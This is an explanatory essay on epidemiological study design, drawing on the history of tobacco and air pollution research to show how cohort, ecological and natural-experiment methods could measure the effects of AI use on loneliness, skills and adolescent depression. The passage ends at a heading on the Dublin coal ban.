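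Non-random errors can bias results in either direction. Workers who worry about losing their skills might understate their reliance on AI, which would hide a harm. Students who have done badly might blame a chatbot and exaggerate their use of it, which could create an association where no effect exists.

Error in measuring a confounder causes the problem that Ernhart raised about lead. If researchers measure the quality of a child's home with a reliability of 0.5, adjusting for it removes only about half of the distortion it causes, and what remains can look like an effect of lead. In a study of AI, the equivalent confounder might be a worker's prior ability or an employer's spending on training. Measuring such confounders badly can produce a false effect, while measuring AI use badly tends to hide a real one, so a study that does both could err in either direction.

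## Following people over time: tobacco and cohort studies of AI use

Even when researchers can measure an exposure, they still have to connect it with an outcome that may not appear for decades. Epidemiologists learned how to do this largely by studying cigarettes. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some physicians thought doctors had merely become better at recognizing the disease. Others suspected car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, coal smoke or tobacco. Traffic and smoking had both increased, so researchers could not tell from national figures which was responsible. Ernest Kennaway, a British cancer researcher, had pointed to cigarettes based on statistical correlations, but *Medicine and the Public* explains that such arguments carried little weight at the time.

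### Patients in twenty London hospitals

For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950), interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital, who did not have cancer. This was a *case-control study*, in which researchers select people with and without an outcome and compare their past exposure.

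Nearly every man in both groups had smoked. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) puts the share of British men who smoked in 1950 at 80%. The comparison therefore depended heavily on the few non-smokers, who were 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer and 27 of the 649 male controls.

Because Doll and Hill chose how many patients of each kind to interview, their data could not show what proportion of smokers develop lung cancer. The data could show a ratio. There were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers among the men with cancer, and 622 to 27 among the controls, so the *odds ratio* was

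(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14.

For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the *relative risk*, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. This estimate was imprecise, since a single additional non-smoker among the men with cancer would have reduced it to about 9. The amount that men smoked provided firmer evidence:

| Cigarettes a day, or equivalent | Men with lung cancer | Male controls | Cancer patients per control |
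|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 0.07 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 0.60 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 0.85 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 1.03 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 1.92 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 2.46 |

The study's main weakness was its reliance on memory. Interviewers questioned 50 of the controls again at least six months later, and the answers were inexact but consistent enough to show large differences between groups. A more serious worry was that people with lung cancer might try harder to remember their smoking, or that interviewers might press them harder. Some patients interviewed as lung cancer cases later turned out not to have the disease. Their reported smoking habits resembled those of the controls, which would be surprising if the belief that a patient had cancer had inflated the answers.

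*Lung Cancer and Tobacco Smoking in Norway* describes another way to address biased recall. The researchers compared patients who had the types of lung tumor suspected of a link to smoking with patients who had other types. All of them had lung tumors, so the two groups had similar reasons to remember or exaggerate their smoking. The association with smoking was about as strong as in other countries.

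### What 34,439 doctors added

In 1951, Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire on smoking to the doctors of the United Kingdom, and 34,439 men returned usable answers. The researchers then followed these men to see who died and of what, so the study did not rely on sick people's memories.

*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) explains that doctors were convenient to study mainly because they had to stay on the medical register to practice, which made them easy to trace. Kinlen recalls that Hill had hired Doll after seeing how completely he traced the people in an earlier survey. After 50 years, the team knew whether 99.2% of the men they had tried to follow were alive or dead.

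The first results appeared in 1954, when only 36 of the doctors had died of lung cancer. All 36 had smoked, and the death rate rose with the amount smoked. A case-control study had found hundreds of patients in 18 months, while following thousands of doctors for more than two years had produced these 36 deaths. The wait was worthwhile because the doctors had described their smoking before they became ill, so a diagnosis could not have influenced their answers.

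A cohort study also measures how large a risk is. Among doctors born in the 1920s, 43% of those who kept smoking cigarettes would die between the ages of 35 and 69, compared with 15% of lifelong non-smokers. Researchers cannot get such percentages from a case-control study alone.

The researchers also didn't have to know in advance which disease to look for. Lung cancer and chronic obstructive lung disease together accounted for only a quarter of the extra deaths among smokers, and coronary heart disease for another quarter. A study that began with lung cancer patients would have missed most of the harm. Recording many causes of death also let the researchers check their result. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) examined 13 cancers for which earlier evidence of a link with smoking was sparse or inconsistent. The 638 deaths from these cancers,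 taken together, were clearly unrelated to smoking. If smokers had simply been less healthy men, or if their death certificates had been biased toward cancer, these deaths should have been more common among them too.

Finally, many of the doctors stopped smoking, and the researchers could follow how long they lived. Men who continued died about ten years earlier, on average, than lifelong non-smokers. Those who stopped at 60, 50, 40 and 30 gained about three, six, nine and ten years of life.

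### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the same statistics could be used against many other features of modern life. This was a fair criticism of national trends, but it did not apply to Doll and Hill's comparison, because both groups of patients lived in the modern world and differed in how much they smoked.

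The companies also promised to pay for research, and the committee they founded, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded scientists for more than four decades. Much of the work was genuine, but a good deal of it concerned heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer rather than the effects of cigarettes. As long as the research continued, the companies could describe the question as open. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memorandum.

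Robert Kehoe had likewise demanded proof of harm from the critics of leaded gasoline. Unlike the lead industry, the tobacco companies did not control the main evidence. Hospitals and a medical register had supplied it, and independent researchers in several countries could collect more.

### Fisher's hidden cause and Cornfield's reply

The most eminent skeptic was Ronald Fisher, a geneticist who had invented much of modern statistics. He smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his objection still deserved an answer. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* and *Nature* in 1957 and 1958, he argued that some people might carry genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In that case, smokers would have more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. He supported the idea with data showing that identical twins had more similar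 smoking habits than fraternal twins. He also suggested that the early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief.

A hidden gene is a confounder, and no cohort study can rule out a confounder that nobody has measured. But Kundi (2006) points out in *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* that just suspecting one is not a scientific objection, because no finite number of tests could refute the suspicion. To reply usefully, researchers had to turn the suspicion into a claim that evidence could contradict.

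The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues did this in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). They asked how strong Fisher's hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a proportion p₁ of smokers and a smaller proportion p₀ of non-smokers carry the factor, and that it multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by b. The relative risk that researchers would then observe is

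[1 + (b − 1)p₁] ÷ [1 + (b − 1)p₀].

This cannot exceed p₁ ÷ p₀, however large b is. At the time, smokers appeared to have about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the hidden factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. That would be impossible if more than about 11% of non-smokers carried it, because more than 100% of smokers would have to.

Even a factor nine times as common among smokers would not explain their excess risk. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried a factor that increased the risk tenfold, smokers would appear to have only 4.8 times the risk. If the factor increased the risk a hundredfold, the figure would be 8.3. Nobody had found a gene, hormone or habit that came close to having such an effect and being so much more common among smokers. Fisher's theory also failed to explain why the disease had become fifteen times as common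 in 25 years, since a population's genes cannot change that quickly.

In January 1964, a committee of ten experts appointed by the US Surgeon General published *Smoking and Health*. The government had let the tobacco industry object to proposed members. The committee combined seven cohort studies with case-control studies, animal experiments and examinations of smokers' lungs. It concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the more limited evidence on women pointed the same way. It estimated that the average male smoker's risk of lung cancer was nine to ten times a non-smoker's. From 1966, American cigarette packets carried a health warning.

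### Why small effects are easier to explain away

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding gave Cornfield's argument a modern form in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). If a confounder is *a* times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*, the largest relative risk that it can produce on its own is

ab ÷ (a + b − 1).

The *E-value* is the value that *a* and *b* would need, if they were equal, to explain the whole of an observed relative risk. Setting both equal to E and solving gives

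E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed relative risk. To explain away a relative risk of 9, a confounder would need associations of about 17.5 with both smoking and lung cancer. One association could be weaker, but only if the other were stronger still.

| Observed relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 9 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 |

Many plausible effects of AI belong near the bottom of this table. In the earlier example of professionals with an AI assistant, a failure rate of 11% instead of 10% is a relative risk of only 1.1. A relative risk of 1.2 could come entirely from a trait that is twice as common among AI users and raises the risk of the outcome by half. Loneliness, a heavy workload or attending a poor school could easily be such a trait.

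A low E-value does not show that an effect is false, because the formula calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the effect away and cannot show that one exists. Researchers calculate it after adjusting for the confounders they have measured, so it applies only to the confounding that remains. A high E-value does not rule out bias from selective dropout or bad measurement. Several weak confounders together can also explain away an effect that none of them could explain away alone.

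Tobacco researchers could therefore leave many other possible causes unmeasured. AI researchers looking for a 10% or 20% rise in risk have to measure those causes carefully in advance, or compare groups that do not differ in them.

### What a survey of lonely teenagers cannot settle

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that people who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

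A larger survey of the same kind could not show whether AI companions cause loneliness, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that 30% of young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely and a quarter of the rest try an AI companion. About a third of all young people would then be users, as in the survey. Among users, 46% would be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely in this example, even though AI has had no effect on anyone. A survey taken on a single day could produce the same percentages if companions had caused all of the difference.

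A third factor, such as an unsafe home, money problems or a lack of supportive relationships, could just as plausibly make a teenager both lonely and more interested in a chatbot. Young people who had no trusted adult outside the family were also more likely to lack friends, both online and in person. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study that linked young people's wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

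An experiment can separate these explanations because it assigns exposure at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, met more people in person and reported more social support. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change measurably. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

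This is good evidence that everyday AI use slightly increased loneliness in that group. An effect this small would have been hard to demonstrate with an observational study. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.1 by VanderWeele and Ding's conversion, so a weak confounder could have produced it in such a study.

The experiment still has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. The difference had grown to 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the experiment ended, but by then only 66% of the one-day group answered, compared with 76% of the two-week group. The participants were also established users, and those who had used ChatGPT longest benefited most from stopping. A two-week break cannot show how five years of AI use would affect a fourteen-year-old, and no ethics committee would let researchers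 assign teenagers to use it for that long. To study such long-term effects, researchers have to follow people who choose for themselves whether to use AI.

### Following Character.AI users for a year

A few such studies have begun. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged with the chatbots at the start tended to be heavily engaged at the end, and those heavily engaged at the end had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. After the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start, the indirect links from early engagement through later engagement to later wellbeing were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Early engagement had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

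These results are consistent with chatbots displacing human company, but they are weaker evidence than readers might expect from a year-long study. The researchers measured later engagement, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same questionnaire. The links among those three have the same problem as the Gallup survey, because people who became unhappy during the year may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

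*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for their first four weeks. Three of the four researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The study had no comparison group, which is a particular problem for a mental health product. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later without any help.

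Nobody can calculate a risk from reports of individual cases without knowing how many people used chatbots in the same way and came to no harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 such reports, in which the median user had been talking to a chatbot for 12 months before the researchers compiled them. The researchers call for studies that follow people forward in time.

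### Designing a better cohort study

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of it. Researchers would track participants' chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs. They would then count new depressive episodes, meaning either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard depression questionnaire for adolescents. Researchers would need to make several more decisions before they could run the study.

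A cohort study would do better to recruit through schools than from a chatbot company's customer list, because schools include non-users and can help researchers find students again. Many depressed adolescents have no diagnosis, so everyone should complete the PHQ-A at the start, and those who already score 11 or more should not count as new cases later. As many participants as possible should join before they begin using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had used Character.AI for at least a month, half of them for more than a year, so the study missed people who had tried the service, felt worse and quit.

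Researchers also need to choose the comparison group carefully. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users of the app Ash with people who had registered but were not active. The active users reported better health, but the researchers rejected a causal interpretation because people had chosen for themselves whether to use the app. Those who stay with an app may be more organized or less ill than those who abandon it.

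**Repeated measurement of exposure.** Doll's team asked about smoking again in 1957, 1966, 1971, 1978 and 1991. Chatbots and the ways people use them change much faster than cigarettes did, so a questionnaire every three months, alongside app logs, would suit a study of AI use better. The questions should stay the same in every round. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to choose one main purpose in the first survey and to rate several in the second, which made change in companionship use harder to measure.

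Parikh and colleagues list earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and relationships with peers as confounders. Researchers need to measure them repeatedly, because some of them change in response to chatbot use. Suppose that heavy use in January damages a girl's friendships by April, and that she then uses the chatbot more because she has fewer friends. Her friendships in April are both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use. Ignoring these friendships leaves a confounder in place, but adjusting for them in the ordinary way removes part of the harm researchers want to measure.

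One solution is to give some participants more weight. Suppose that 100 adolescents have few friends in April, and that 80 of them go on to use chatbots heavily while 20 do not. Each of the 80 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 20 as 5, so both groups stand for the same 100 adolescents. Once researchers do this at every level of friendship, friendships in April no longer predict later chatbot use, but the data still include the harm that came through lost friendships. The method works only for confounders that researchers have measured, and it becomes unstable if almost everyone in a group behaves the same way.

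**Outcome.** All participants should complete the same questionnaire on the same schedule, whatever their AI use. If worried parents took only heavy users to a doctor, heavy users would have more diagnoses even with no more depression. The researchers should also name their main outcome before collecting data. Liao, Speirs and colleagues (2020), in *When “facts” are not facts*, criticize a Danish cohort study of 1,085,172 children in which the investigators made 90 comparisons between fertility treatments and childhood cancers. With 90 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

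1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%.

Three of the comparisons were statistically significant, and newspapers reported that freezing embryos doubled the risk of cancer, a finding based on 14 cases. A cohort study of AI could easily produce as many comparisons by testing several products, purposes and symptoms. The doctors' study also covered dozens of causes of death, but its researchers began with lung cancer in mind, and the association between smoking and lung cancer was far too strong to be a chance result among many comparisons.

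Dropout is most damaging when it depends on both exposure and outcome. Suppose 150 of 1,000 heavy AI users become depressed, compared with 100 of 1,000 non-users. Half of the depressed heavy users return for the final survey, as do four-fifths of everyone else. The researchers would find depression in 75 of 755 returning heavy users and 80 of 800 returning non-users. Both rates are about 10%, so the study would miss the harm entirely, even though the two groups returned at similar rates overall (76% and 80%).

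Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly people who were no longer active on the website where they were recruited. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but they acknowledge that this cannot correct for differences they did not observe. The doctors' study largely avoided the problem because death records do not depend on anyone's willingness to answer. An AI study could ask participants at the start for permission to consult their school, health or employment records.

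**Reverse causation.** Depression may lead adolescents to use chatbots, as Fisher thought early cancer might lead people to smoke. It may also lead them to stop using chatbots. Doll and colleagues found that doctors who gave up smoking between the ages of 55 and 64 had a somewhat higher death rate at those ages than men who continued. Some had given up because they were already ill, but a careless reader of the figures could have concluded that quitting was dangerous.

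Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring mood before each period of use and leaving a gap between exposure and outcome. For example, they could relate depression in December to chatbot use up to September, assuming that an episode that began in December had little influence on behavior three months earlier. If the association disappears when they lengthen the gap, early symptoms were probably driving use. But too long a gap would also hide a harm that acts quickly.

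### How many people a study needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of exposed and unexposed people who have the outcome. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 10% to 11%, the formula gives the figure quoted earlier for a test of unaided skill:

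7.85 × (0.0979 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 14,700 people per group.

For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives about 680. It divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

These numbers refer to people who complete the study. If only 37% return, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to enroll about 39,600 people per group to detect the one-point rise. The larger sample would restore the study's precision, but it would not remove the bias that arises if the people who leave differ in relevant ways from those who stay.

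### Waiting for the harm

The delay between an exposure and its effect is the *latency* of the harm. For smoking it was so long that even the doctors' study understated the harm for decades. In the 1950s, cigarette smokers in their seventies and eighties died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers of the same age. By the 1990s, the ratio was 2.83. It rose because the old men of the 1950s had grown up when cigarettes were uncommon, while those of the 1990s had mostly smoked them since youth. Doll and colleagues concluded that results from the first 20 years had substantially underestimated the hazard, and that the full effect of a rise in smoking among the young can take more than 50 years to appear.

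The latency of AI's effects is unknown and probably varies by outcome. Loneliness changed within two weeks in the deactivation experiment. A professional's unaided skill might take months or years to fade, and the effect of a missed first job on a career could take a decade to show. A two-year study that finds no harm is therefore evidence only about harms that appear within two years.

The age at which people start may matter as much as the number of years. Today's 45-year-old lawyer learned to write and argue before using a language model, and may resemble a smoker who started late. People who have used AI since primary school have not yet entered the workforce, so no study of working adults can include them. Waiting for them is also a problem because, unlike cigarettes, the models that participants use at the start of a 20-year study will be long obsolete by its end.

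### When almost everyone is exposed

As an exposure spreads, unexposed people become scarce. Only 17% of the doctors in the British study had never smoked. Just 18 of these men died of lung cancer between the ages of 35 and 84, too few for stable death rates, and the researchers had to take the rates for non-smokers from a larger American study. That was acceptable because the effect was enormous: current smokers died of lung cancer at 15.9 times the expected rate. Researchers looking for a rise from 10% to 11% would need many more unexposed people, and the total size of the study grows quickly as their share falls:

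| Share of participants who are unexposed | Total participants needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,500 |
| 17% | 50,800 |
| 10% | 79,200 |
| 2% | 361,000 |

The last people still avoiding AI will also be unusual. They may be poorer, older, more suspicious of technology or in jobs where AI is of little use, and each of these traits could affect the outcome. Comparing them with AI users would then become less reliable as well as more expensive.

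Doll faced a similar shortage in *Mortality from Lung Cancer among Non-smokers* (1953). If a non-smoker had to be someone who had never tried tobacco, he wrote, there would probably be no male non-smokers in England. He therefore defined a non-smoker as anyone who had never smoked as much as one cigarette a day for a year. AI researchers could compare heavy use with light use, or study one kind of use at a time. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in May 2026, so a large comparison group still exists for that kind of use. Researchers who enroll non-users now will have a record of their lives before any such use, which nobody will be able to reconstruct later.

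Doll also noted that non-smokers breathe other people's smoke. This made the measured difference between his groups slightly too small, but smokers still inhaled far more smoke than the people around them. With AI, other people's use could matter more than a person's own for some harms, such as the loss of junior jobs.

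## Comparing places and periods: air pollution and population-level studies of AI

If everyone in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who studied only that country would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used this example in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). Because everyone smoked the same amount, differences in susceptibility, not smoking, would explain why some people fell ill and others did not. No case-control or cohort study within the country could detect the effect of smoking.

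Rose distinguished between why some people in a population get a disease and why the population has so much of it. He compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. The whole range of readings was higher in London, so an ordinary pressure for a civil servant would have been unusual among the nomads. A study confined to London might explain why one civil servant had higher pressure than another, but not why nearly all of them had higher pressure than the nomads.

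People who live in the same city breathe much the same air, so air pollution researchers have had to compare places or periods with different amounts of exposure. Researchers studying ambient exposure to AI have to do the same, since graduates who look for work in one national market all face whatever AI has done to it. The simplest way is an *ecological study*, which compares averages for whole groups, such as cities or occupations. Air pollution researchers learned both the uses and the dangers of such comparisons.

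### Excess deaths in London

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. Many people died of bronchitis, pneumonia and heart disease, but these diseases killed Londoners every winter, and no physician could tell which patients would have survived if the air had been cleaner. Statisticians instead calculated the *excess deaths*, which are recorded deaths minus the number expected at that time of year. The Irish Heart Foundation's *Air Pollution and Mortality on the Island of Ireland* (2023) gives an early figure of more than 4,000 and a later estimate of nearly 12,000.

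Much of the gap comes from the weeks after the fog lifted. Deaths stayed high into early 1953, and the government blamed influenza. Michelle Bell and Devra Davis reexamined the records in 2001 and argued that influenza could account for only a fraction of these deaths. Both sides accepted the same death count but disagreed about how many people would have died without the smoke.

The fog was sudden, so researchers could compare deaths during it with deaths in earlier weeks and years. This comparison is not possible in a city whose air is moderately dirty every day for forty years. Its death rate may be slightly too high throughout, and will look normal to anyone who studies only that city. Researchers therefore began to compare dirtier cities with cleaner ones.

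### How averages mislead

William Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) showed that comparing places can give the wrong answer about the people who live in them. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53, but individual immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate, with a correlation of about 0.12. The two results differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was highly literate. Drawing a conclusion about individuals from group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*.

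The same thing could happen in a study of AI. Consider two invented regions in which AI use raises the risk of some bad outcome by five percentage points:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI | 20% | 60% |
| Bad outcomes among non-users | 10% | 4% |
| Bad outcomes among users | 15% | 9% |
| Bad outcomes overall | 11% | 7% |

Region B has more AI and a lower rate of bad outcomes than the other region, although users do worse than non-users in both. Its rate is lower because its people were better off to begin with, perhaps through higher incomes or better schools.

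A researcher who had only the overall rates would divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

(7 − 11) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = −10.

This suggests that if a whole population took up AI, its rate of bad outcomes would fall by ten points, when it would actually rise by five. The error comes from the non-users' rates, which differ by six points for reasons unrelated to AI:

−10 = 5 + (4 − 10) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2).

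When regions differ only slightly in AI use, dividing the difference in their outcomes by that small difference in use magnifies any gap in their starting points, so even a minor gap can obscure the effect. Comparisons between countries, such as political scientists' studies of oil wealth and democracy, have a similar problem with starting points.

One remedy is to collect data on individuals in each region, and another is to follow the regions over time. If use in region A grew from 20% to 40% and nothing else changed, its rate would rise from 11% to 12%. Dividing that one-point rise by the 0.2 increase in use gives the correct answer, five points. Air pollution researchers tried both, starting with individual data.

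### Six cities and 8,111 adults

Critics of the early American comparisons objected that the researchers had not directly controlled for smoking and other risks, so people in industrial towns might have died sooner because they smoked more. Douglas Dockery, Arden Pope and colleagues answered this objection with a cohort study, *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993). They asked adults in six cities about smoking and other risks, monitored the air, and followed 8,111 of them for 14 to 16 years. Fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and can travel deep into the lungs, averaged about 11 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³) in Portage, Wisconsin, and about 30 in Steubenville, Ohio.

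After adjustment for smoking and the other risk factors, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.47. Pollution was associated with deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not with deaths from all other causes combined. As in the study of British doctors, this pattern made generally poor health a less likely explanation.

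The evidence was still much easier to challenge than the evidence on smoking. By the E-value formula introduced earlier, a confounder would need associations of only about 1.8 with both pollution and death to explain a ratio of 1.26, compared with 17.5 for the link between smoking and lung cancer. The researchers had also measured smoking for each person but pollution only for each city. The 8,111 participants therefore had only six levels of exposure among them, and any other cause of death that followed a similar order across the six cities could have produced the result.

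Adding cities reduces this problem. *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study* (Pope, Dockery and colleagues, 1995) matched pollution records from 151 metropolitan areas with data on 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1982. Over seven years, the death rate was 17% higher in the areas with the most fine particles than in those with the least. Pollution was again associated with deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not with other deaths. The researchers conceded that they could not rule out unmeasured factors that vary with pollution.

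A standard formula shows how much the number of places matters. If each place contains *m* participants, and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between places, then

effective sample size = number of participants ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose a study of regional AI exposure has 100,000 participants, and 1% of the variation in the outcome lies between regions. If the participants live in ten regions, they provide as much information about regional exposure as 990 independent people. If they live in 1,000 regions, the equivalent is about 50,000 people. Researchers who compare a handful of countries with different AI laws will therefore learn little more by surveying another million people in each.

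Recent pollution cohorts, drawn from administrative records, have grown to between 7 and 69 million people. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* explains that these cohorts represent whole nations and lose few participants, but include less detail about each person. However many people the records cover, researchers cannot use them to answer the objection that led to the Six Cities study if they omit smoking.

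### The dispute over the data

In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on fine particles, relying heavily on these two cohorts. Power plant operators faced large costs, and critics in industry and Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard team had promised its participants confidentiality and refused to publish their health records. Opponents accused the researchers of relying on "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

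Harvard and the American Cancer Society eventually gave the records to an independent team chosen by the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund. The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, checked the data against original questionnaires and death certificates and published its reanalysis in 2000. The team found few errors and calculated a ratio of 1.28 for the Six Cities, close to the original 1.26.

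Krewski's team then tried many other models and added social and economic data about the cities. The association with mortality persisted, but the estimates from the larger cohort shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighboring cities. The team also found that people with less education had higher risks from pollution and that sulfur dioxide was also associated with mortality.

Studies of AI will probably face the same dispute, since people's conversations with chatbots can be as private as their medical histories. Parikh and colleagues recommend independent audits, mandatory data-sharing and access arrangements that protect privacy. The HEI reanalysis is a precedent for all three, except that its data-sharing was not legally required. It also had the advantage of funding from both the regulator and an affected industry.

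### A steel mill shuts for a year

Even the best cohort study compares different people in different places. A *natural experiment* can avoid this by using a change in exposure that researchers did not arrange and that is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Utah Valley had one when a labor dispute closed a steel mill that had produced about half the valley's fine particles. Dockery (2020), in *Air Pollution Accountability Studies*, dates the strike from July 1986 to August 1987.

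For *Respiratory disease associated with community air pollution and a steel mill* (1989), Pope, an economist at the local Brigham Young University, collected hospital records from before, during and after the closure. In winters when the mill was open, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometers across was nearly double its level in the winter of the closure, and two to three times as many children entered hospital with respiratory illness. The air was relatively stagnant during the closure, which should have made pollution worse, so the weather did not explain the cleaner air.

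A mild year for viruses could still have caused the drop in admissions, so Pope looked at two other Utah valleys that the mill did not affect. According to an abstract quoted by The Daily Universe, the university's student newspaper, bronchitis and asthma admissions among preschool children in Utah Valley were about twice as frequent when the mill was operating, and there was no similar difference in the Salt Lake or Cache valleys.

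This reasoning is the basis of *difference-in-differences*, which estimates the effect as

(change in the exposed place) − (change in the comparison place).

The subtraction removes differences that stay constant. Cache Valley had more smokers and colder winters than Utah Valley, but that did not matter as long as those gaps stayed the same. The subtraction also removes events that affect both places equally, such as a statewide influenza outbreak. The remaining difference is the effect of the mill, provided that the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call *parallel trends*. Researchers can check whether the places changed in parallel beforehand, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

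Comparisons with other valleys could not rule out other effects of the strike. Dockery lists an economic downturn, lost medical insurance and people moving away. Steelworkers who had lost their insurance might have kept wheezing children at home, which would have reduced admissions even if the children's lungs were no healthier. The rise in admissions after the mill reopened does not rule out these explanations either, because jobs and insurance would have returned along with the smoke.

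Deaths are a better outcome in this respect because authorities record them whether or not the person had insurance. In *Mortality Effects of a Copper Smelter Strike*, Pope, Rodermund and Gee (2007) studied an eight-and-a-half-month strike in 1967 and 1968 that affected four southwestern states. Copper smelters produced about 90% of sulfate emissions there, and sulfate particles in the air fell by about 60% during the strike. Pope and his coauthors estimated that deaths fell by 2.5% (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.0%).

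### Cleaner air at the Atlanta Olympics

A comparison group can also overturn a promising result. During the 1996 Olympic Games, Atlanta discouraged driving, and weekday morning peak traffic fell by 22%. Ozone levels fell too, and acute asthma events among children dropped by 11% to 44%, depending on the source of the records. Less traffic seemed to have led to cleaner air and healthier children.

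Ozone had also fallen in other Georgia cities, as Dockery shows:

| Mean ozone (parts per billion) | Before the Games | During the Games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 69 | 46 | −23 |
| Augusta | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Columbus | 59 | 44 | −15 |
| Savannah | 50 | 36 | −14 |

Ozone in the other three cities fell by about 14 parts per billion on average, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that Atlanta's traffic measures lowered ozone by about 9. But this calculation assumes that the weather lowers ozone by the same *amount* everywhere. If it lowers ozone by the same *percentage*, Atlanta would have dropped to about 52 parts per billion without the traffic measures, and their estimated effect shrinks to about 6. Neither assumption is obviously right, and the data from before the Games may fit both.

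*Accountability studies* (Brauer, 2017) describes a more thorough analysis by Jennifer Peel and colleagues. They concluded that drivers had changed when they traveled but had not driven less overall, and that regional weather probably explained the fall in ozone. They also found little evidence of fewer emergency visits after adjusting for the season. Children's asthma emergencies are usually less common in midsummer than in the weeks after school resumes.

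### The Dublin coal ban

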